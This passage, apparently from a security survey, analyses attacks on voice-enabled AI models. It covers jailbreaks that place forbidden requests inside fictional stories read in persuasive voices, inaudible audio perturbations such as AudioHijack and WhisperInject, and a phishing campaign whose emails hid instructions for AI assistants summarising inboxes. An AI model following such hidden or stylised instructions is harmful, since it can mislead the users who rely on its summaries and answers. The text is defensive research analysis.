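Speaking style can also influence a model. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this effect with synthetic voices that sounded authoritative, warm or urgent. The attacker here is the user, who wants the model to answer a forbidden request and so has no need to hide the sound from anyone.

Most of the tests wrapped the request in a fictional story, a known way of getting around safety training. On one set of requests, GPT-4o Realtime gave a harmful answer to 44.4% of the stories in writing, 48.1% when they were read in a neutral voice and 57.9% when they were read in the most effective of five styles. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the benefit of style, because the best of the five was picked after the results were known. Without the story, style made almost no difference. An urgent voice raised the success rate on plain requests from 1.0%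 to 1.6% with GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about two and four more requests out of 300, respectively.

Yu and colleagues also report a higher success rate than AdvWave, an attack best known for optimising audio with gradients. On the same set, their attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on GPT-4o Realtime, compared with 89.0% for AdvWave, and 98.3% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 89.6%. However, the version of AdvWave they tested used no computed perturbation. A language model reworded the request over 30 rounds, and a speech synthesiser read it out. The test therefore shows that style can add to the effect of rewording, but it doesn't show whether a persuasive voice beats optimised audio. The stylised attack also had more chances to succeed, because the test kept its most successful style in each round.

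The table compares what the different attacks require.

| Attack | Access to the model | What a person would hear | Delivery in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioHijack | All parameters, or those of a close relative | Probably a slight echo | File |
| WhisperInject | All parameters | A harmless phrase, possibly distorted | File |
| Encoder-only attack | The encoder's parameters | The original speech with added noise | File |
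| Foreign-language instruction | None | A second voice | File and loudspeaker |
| Persuasive voice | None | The whole request | File |

No study has compared optimised and spoken instructions on the same models, with the same goals and listeners, so their success rates can't show which is more dangerous. The main advantage of optimisation is concealment, which matters when the user is listening to the recording. If an agent downloads and processes an audio file that nobody listens to, a clearly spoken command may work just as well, and it can also work on closed models that AudioHijack has not been shown to attack successfully.

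### Reports of real attacks

The public accounts of hidden-audio attacks from 2026 describe demonstrations. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) is an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it records research rather than a crime. According to its summary, marked as AI-generated, the attacks can hijack smart speakers, which Chen and colleagues did not test. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* also covers the AudioHijack study, ahead of its presentation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Neither documents an attacker using an optimised recording against a real target.

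These few accounts can't establish that it has never happened. A successful attack would be easy to miss, because the victim hears nothing suspicious and the service's log may show only an ordinary tool call after an ordinary request. A refusal or a wrong transcript looks like the mistakes these systems make every day. To prove an attack, someone would have to keep the original audio and examine it.

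If each attack independently had a 1% chance of being recognised and made public, there would be a 37% chance of no reports after 100 attacks (0.99 to the power of 100). After 1,000 attacks, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. The real rate is unknown, but the example shows why a lack of reports is better evidence against large campaigns than against a few targeted attacks.

Attackers already use hidden instructions in text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. These instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino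 does not report how many assistants followed the instructions.

Text attacks are easier to carry out and investigate than audio attacks. The sender can hide a sentence in an HTML comment or in invisible characters, without a graphics card or a copy of the model. The email stays in the mailbox, where a security company can read the hidden sentence. The phishing campaign makes real audio attacks more plausible because the same motives apply, but it also shows that criminals have an easier method.

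The defences also differ. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before an email reaches an AI system, which changes nothing the recipient would see. Audio is harder to clean, because a perturbation shaped like an echo is part of the sound people hear. Barracuda's advice to require human approval for payments applies more easily to audio, because it works whether the false instruction arrived as text, as a perturbation or as a voice in the next room.
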